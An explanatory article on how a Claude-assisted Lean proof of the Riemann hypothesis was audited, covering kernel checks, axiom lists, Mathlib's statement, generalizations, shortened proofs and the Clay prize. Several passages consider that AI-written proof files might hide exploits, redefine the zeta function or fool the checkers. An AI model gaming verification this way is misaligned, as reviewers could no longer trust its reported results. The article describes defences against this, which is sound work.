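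Two independent tools then compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's proposition `RiemannHypothesis` and found that they match. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Sutherland used con-leche's comparison function on five target statements (the hypothesis and several related ones). The release includes proofs of all five. Without this check, one of the 175,187 files could redefine the zeta function or prove something weaker under the right name, and a reader would be unlikely to notice.

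These comparisons were fairly easy to set up because Alpöge had used Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis and, according to the joint statement, Mathlib is the code's only direct dependency. To see what he proved, a reader can look up one definition in Mathlib and ignore all 17 million lines.

### Which axioms does it use?

Each of the five main theorems depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out unfinished lemmas, native evaluation and any axiom that assumes the hypothesis or something close to it. The axiom list takes little work to check, even for a proof of this size.

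The list doesn't show assumptions added as hypotheses of the theorem, but the statement comparison detects them. It compares the theorem's statement with the bare proposition `RiemannHypothesis`, so a theorem of the form "if P holds, then the Riemann hypothesis holds" would not match.

### Are the checkers right?

The joint statement says that the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hostile code in the source files therefore had no chance to interfere with them. The results from the statement and the log are:

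| Checker | Result | Time | Failure it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, module by module | accepts all 175,187 | not reported | theorems that bypassed the kernel |
| nanoda | accepts the export | 27 min 42 s | a fault found only in the official C++ code |
| con-leche | accepts the export | 3 min 15 s | a mistake in the checking algorithm |
| con-ron | accepts the export | not reported | a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime that misleads con-leche |
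| Lean4Lean | accepts all modules, five of them on a second run | not reported | a fault that the official kernel and nanoda happen to share |

The export is about ten times the size of Mathlib's, but con-leche took only about twice as long to check it as its reported time for Mathlib, presumably because Sutherland used a machine with more cores.

Lean4Lean initially hit its step limit on five modules. Sutherland raised the limit and reran the checker, which then accepted all five. This differs from sampling a language-model judge until it approves, because a checker that runs out of steps has neither accepted nor rejected the proof, and a higher limit only lets it apply the same rules for longer.

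menow.fr describes the log as updated at 16:10 UTC on 22 November. By then the official kernel had accepted every module separately, but two of Sutherland's longer runs with it were still going. The joint statement already listed the official kernel among the programs used on the export, so these runs seem to repeat a check that others had completed. Their slowness isn't alarming, because at the speed it reaches on Mathlib, the official kernel would need about six hours for this file.

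Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. His repetition mainly rules out a damaged download or a mistake in one person's setup.

Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof that con-leche accepted, and Anthropic stood to gain from the result, so it matters that nanoda, which has a different author, accepted the Riemann proof too. A bogus proof would have to exploit a flaw in nanoda and another in the official kernel, and also get past con-leche and con-ron. The Collatz case means this can't be ruled out, but it is unlikely, because the kernels can only read the file as data.

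### Is the logic sound?

To address possible flaws in Lean's logic, the joint statement cites the correctness proofs of con-leche and con-ron, which assume that the set theory behind them is consistent. ENTER.CO's article wrongly credits nanoda with such a guarantee too. Nanoda is an independent checker without a correctness proof, so relying on it alone gives less assurance than the article suggests.

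As with Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean's consistency is enough to make the accepted theorem true. One way to see this uses a result of the number theorist Jeffrey Lagarias. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let H(n) be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. Lagarias proved that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every whole number n from 1 upwards,

σ(n) ≤ H(n) + e^H(n) · ln H(n).

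For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality narrowly holds. If the Riemann hypothesis were false, the inequality would fail for some n. That failure could be proved in Lean by calculation, and Lagarias's equivalence would turn it into a disproof of the hypothesis, contradicting the existing proof. Anyone who accepts the kernels' results and believes that Lean is consistent must therefore accept the hypothesis, whatever they think about inaccessible cardinals.

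### Does the statement mean what Riemann meant?

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they developed the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. In Mathlib it looks like this:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
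```

The first clause, `∀ (s : ℂ)`, means "for every complex number s". The three clauses with underscores are unnamed hypotheses, so the claim applies only to those s that meet all three conditions.

`riemannZeta s = 0` means that s is a zero, provided that `riemannZeta` is Riemann's function. Its definition in Mathlib uses integrals of another function and is hard to recognize. But Mathlib proves that `riemannZeta` equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ... when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By the identity theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties, so a reader who understands these two facts doesn't need to read the definition.

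The condition `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` excludes the trivial zeros. Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so n + 1 starts at 1 and the excluded numbers are −2, −4, −6 and so on. Lean converts n to a complex number before multiplying, so the minus sign has its usual meaning.

The definition includes `s ≠ 1` because the zeta function has no value at 1 and grows without limit near it. Lean still assigns a number to `riemannZeta 1`, but that number has no mathematical significance. If it happened to be 0, a definition without this clause would require 1 to have real part 1/2, making the formal hypothesis false for a reason unrelated to primes.

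The clause isn't needed, because 1 is not a zero of the zeta function as Lean defines it. Mathlib builds the function partly from 1/(1 − s), which at s = 1 is 1/0, and in Lean that is 0. The remaining terms give (γ − ln 4π)/2, or roughly −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Mathlib contains a proof that 1 is not a zero, but with the clause in place, nobody has to look for it.

The conclusion, `s.re = 1 / 2`, means that s has real part 1/2. The real part is a real number, so Lean divides 1 by 2 in the real numbers and gets one half.

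The zeta function has infinitely many nontrivial zeros, including one at about 1/2 + 14.13i, so the hypotheses can be satisfied and the theorem is not vacuous. Dropping the condition `s ≠ 1` leaves the claim unchanged, while dropping either of the other two makes it false.

The statement's history also supports it. Experts reviewed it for Mathlib, as Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* notes, and it was published about a year and a half before the proof existed.

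#### Equivalent statements as a test

Sutherland also tested whether he could use the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. By 1 December people had verified some of its consequences for the distribution of primes by computer, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

Lagarias's inequality is a good test because its formal version uses only divisors, fractions, the exponential function and the logarithm. If Lean accepts a proof of it, then the Riemann hypothesis holds by Lagarias's theorem, even if something is wrong with Mathlib's zeta function. A reader can therefore check simpler definitions and rely on a published theorem instead of checking the definition of the zeta function. This works only if the statement implies the hypothesis. A weaker consequence about primes would be a useful test of the definitions, but it could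 be true even if the hypothesis were false.

Brandon Gomes and Alex Kontorovich had written an earlier Lean version of the hypothesis, and Loeffler and Stoll did not attempt to prove theirs equivalent to it. Once both versions have proofs, they are trivially equivalent, as any two theorems are. Proving that the two versions of the zeta function have the same zeros would be much more informative.

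### What "generalized" covers

Alpöge's proof establishes Riemann's conjecture for both the zeta function and all Dirichlet L-functions. Dirichlet introduced these functions to study primes in arithmetic progressions, such as the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Each one replaces the 1s in the numerators of the zeta function's sum with a Dirichlet character, which is a repeating pattern, of any length, that respects multiplication. For example, the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives the sum 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + ...

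This generalized statement needs a separate check. The pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 keeps only the odd terms and gives the function (1 − 2⁻ˢ) · ζ(s). The first factor is zero at s = 2πi/ln 2, or about 9.06i, which has real part 0, so a formalizer who copied the three conditions from Mathlib's definition would get a false statement. The usual remedy is to consider only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1, and a reader should look for that restriction. The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis, as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) points out. For the generalized one, the main evidence is Sutherland's comparison, together with whatever care went into writing its targets.

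Mathematicians also use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for the same claim about several larger families of functions. Every number field, which is the fractions extended by a root of some polynomial, has its own Dedekind zeta function. If we add i, the square root of −1, that function is ζ(s) times the Dirichlet L-function with the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0, so the proof covers it. If we add the cube root of 2, the second factor is not a Dirichlet L-function, and the proof doesn't cover it. The proof doesn't cover the L-functions of elliptic curves either. A paper that assumes "the generalized Riemann hypothesis" may still depend on an open conjecture, so its readers have to find out which version it uses.

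On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension to the Dedekind zeta functions of two classes of number fields, the totally real fields and the CM fields. The field generated by the cube root of 2 belongs to neither class. An independent check the next day confirmed that the Lean code builds and that it uses three external axioms, as Axiom Math had disclosed. These axioms are meant to state published results that nobody has formalized. Someone still has to compare each axiom with the published theorem, because an axiom that is slightly too strong could be false. Root.cz rightly treats this result as unconfirmed.

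### The comparison with Fermat's Last Theorem

Claude's September formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is of similar size, at about 13 million lines. According to Mereja, the first attempt with many agents stalled because they lost track of the state of the project. The formalization succeeded after the team gave them a shared graph of which theorems depended on which. The agents also used files from a human effort that Kevin Buzzard had been leading at Imperial College London, which had an 86-page plan.

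The mechanical part of the audit was much the same. Lean accepted the proof with its standard axioms, and a comparison tool matched the theorem with Mathlib's. With its definitions unfolded, Mathlib's statement is:

```
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ,
  a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

It contains no subtraction, no division and no function with an arbitrary value at some point. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check it in a minute, while understanding the Riemann hypothesis requires some complex analysis.

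The larger difference is that Fermat's Last Theorem already had a proof that mathematicians had checked. Wiles's argument had been in print since 1995, after he and Richard Taylor spent a year repairing a gap found in review, and number theorists had studied and extended it for three decades. If a bug shared by all the kernels had let a faulty formalization through, Anthropic would have lost an achievement, but the theorem would have stood. On 21 November, mathematicians had plenty of reasons to suspect that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but the only evidence of a proof was that programs had accepted one.

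### Verification and understanding

By early December, people were using the word "verified" for three different things. One was that several programs had accepted the proof file, a result that anyone with a large enough computer can reproduce.

The joint statement gives its signatories' judgement that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Their certification of the formal statement depends on people having read Mathlib's definition and recognized Riemann's conjecture in it. The certification is persuasive because the definition is short and the reasons for trusting it are public.

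Acceptance by mathematicians who understand the argument is much slower. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects reactions from several newspapers and magazines. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that mathematics is about why something is true, and that the release doesn't explain this at all. Brian Conrad of Stanford found it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had published a proof without fully understanding it.

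None of these critics disputes the kernels' result. They object to what it leaves out, and I think they are right that this is a real loss, though a temporary one if the explanations now being written hold up. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London gives the practical reason in HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, which is that people who understand a proof can build on it, develop new areas of mathematics and make the next conjectures. Terence Tao calls the knowledge that normally surrounds a proof, such as which approaches fail and which steps matter, its "penumbra". A human author has usually acquired this knowledge during months of failed attempts and includes some of it in the paper. Alpöge has acknowledged that parts of the argument use mathematics he hasn't mastered.

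#### How long is the argument?

Early reports gave the length of the ordinary-language argument as more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge had mentioned this figure himself, and said he'd withheld the text because it was unreadable. On 23 November he explained that the number was a joke, and he later apologized for it. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) still presented the figure as fact in December.

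On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released two much shorter versions of the formal proof. One has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and the other, which is more readable, has about 300,000. The 76,000-line version proves the same five main statements and passed its own independent checks. At 1,000 lines a day, it would take about two and a half months to read, compared with almost 48 years for Alpöge's files.

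Shortening the proof also strengthens the audit. A small exploit hidden in the original would have had to survive a rewrite that removed more than 99% of the lines, and then go unnoticed by the people who study the rest. The two versions aren't fully independent evidence, because the same company and the same model produced both.

#### Explanations for people

Rubinstein's published guide divides the basic argument into 15 steps. The argument connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and with theta functions, a kind of highly symmetric infinite series. One central idea is to construct objects that are divisible by very high powers of certain primes and yet can't be very large. These properties conflict, just as a nonzero whole number divisible by 1,024 can't be smaller than 1,024 in size. The proof uses a much more elaborate version of this conflict to limit how far the primes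 can stray from their expected distribution, and the limit has the exponent 1/2 that the hypothesis requires.

Two longer accounts try to write out the whole argument in ordinary mathematical language. A project called rh-lean-roadmap has produced 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has produced 1,155. Saha had guessed that a joint effort could bring the proof below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000, so both are already close to his lower figure. But AI systems did much of the writing, and no person had reviewed either text in full by 1 December. As with any machine translation of mathematics, a sentence in the exposition may differ from the Lean lemma it is supposed to explain, and the kernel checks only the lemma.

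On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a six-page note based on Alpöge's proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. It presents the central mechanism and leaves out most of the computational detail. Specialists can use such a note to see why the argument might work and decide which parts to examine, but it can't replace the omitted details.

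In October OpenAI released a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result. Within weeks Radziwiłł said he had reduced its argument to half a page. Alpöge's proof draws on far more mathematics, so we can't count on a similar reduction.

#### The Clay Mathematics Institute

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The institute's board can relax the conditions for publication on the recommendation of its scientific advisers. The rules don't mention kernels, and posting a Lean archive on a personal website doesn't start this process.

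The institute's website still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on 22 November. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historically significant, but told the BBC that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge would receive the prize, since "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". By 3 December the institute had moved the hypothesis from its unsolved problems to its "Active problems", according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*. The headline overstates this move as recognition of a solution. The institute must still wait for a qualifying publication and then for the two years to pass, and decide whether to convene a committee of experts to examine the proof in detail.
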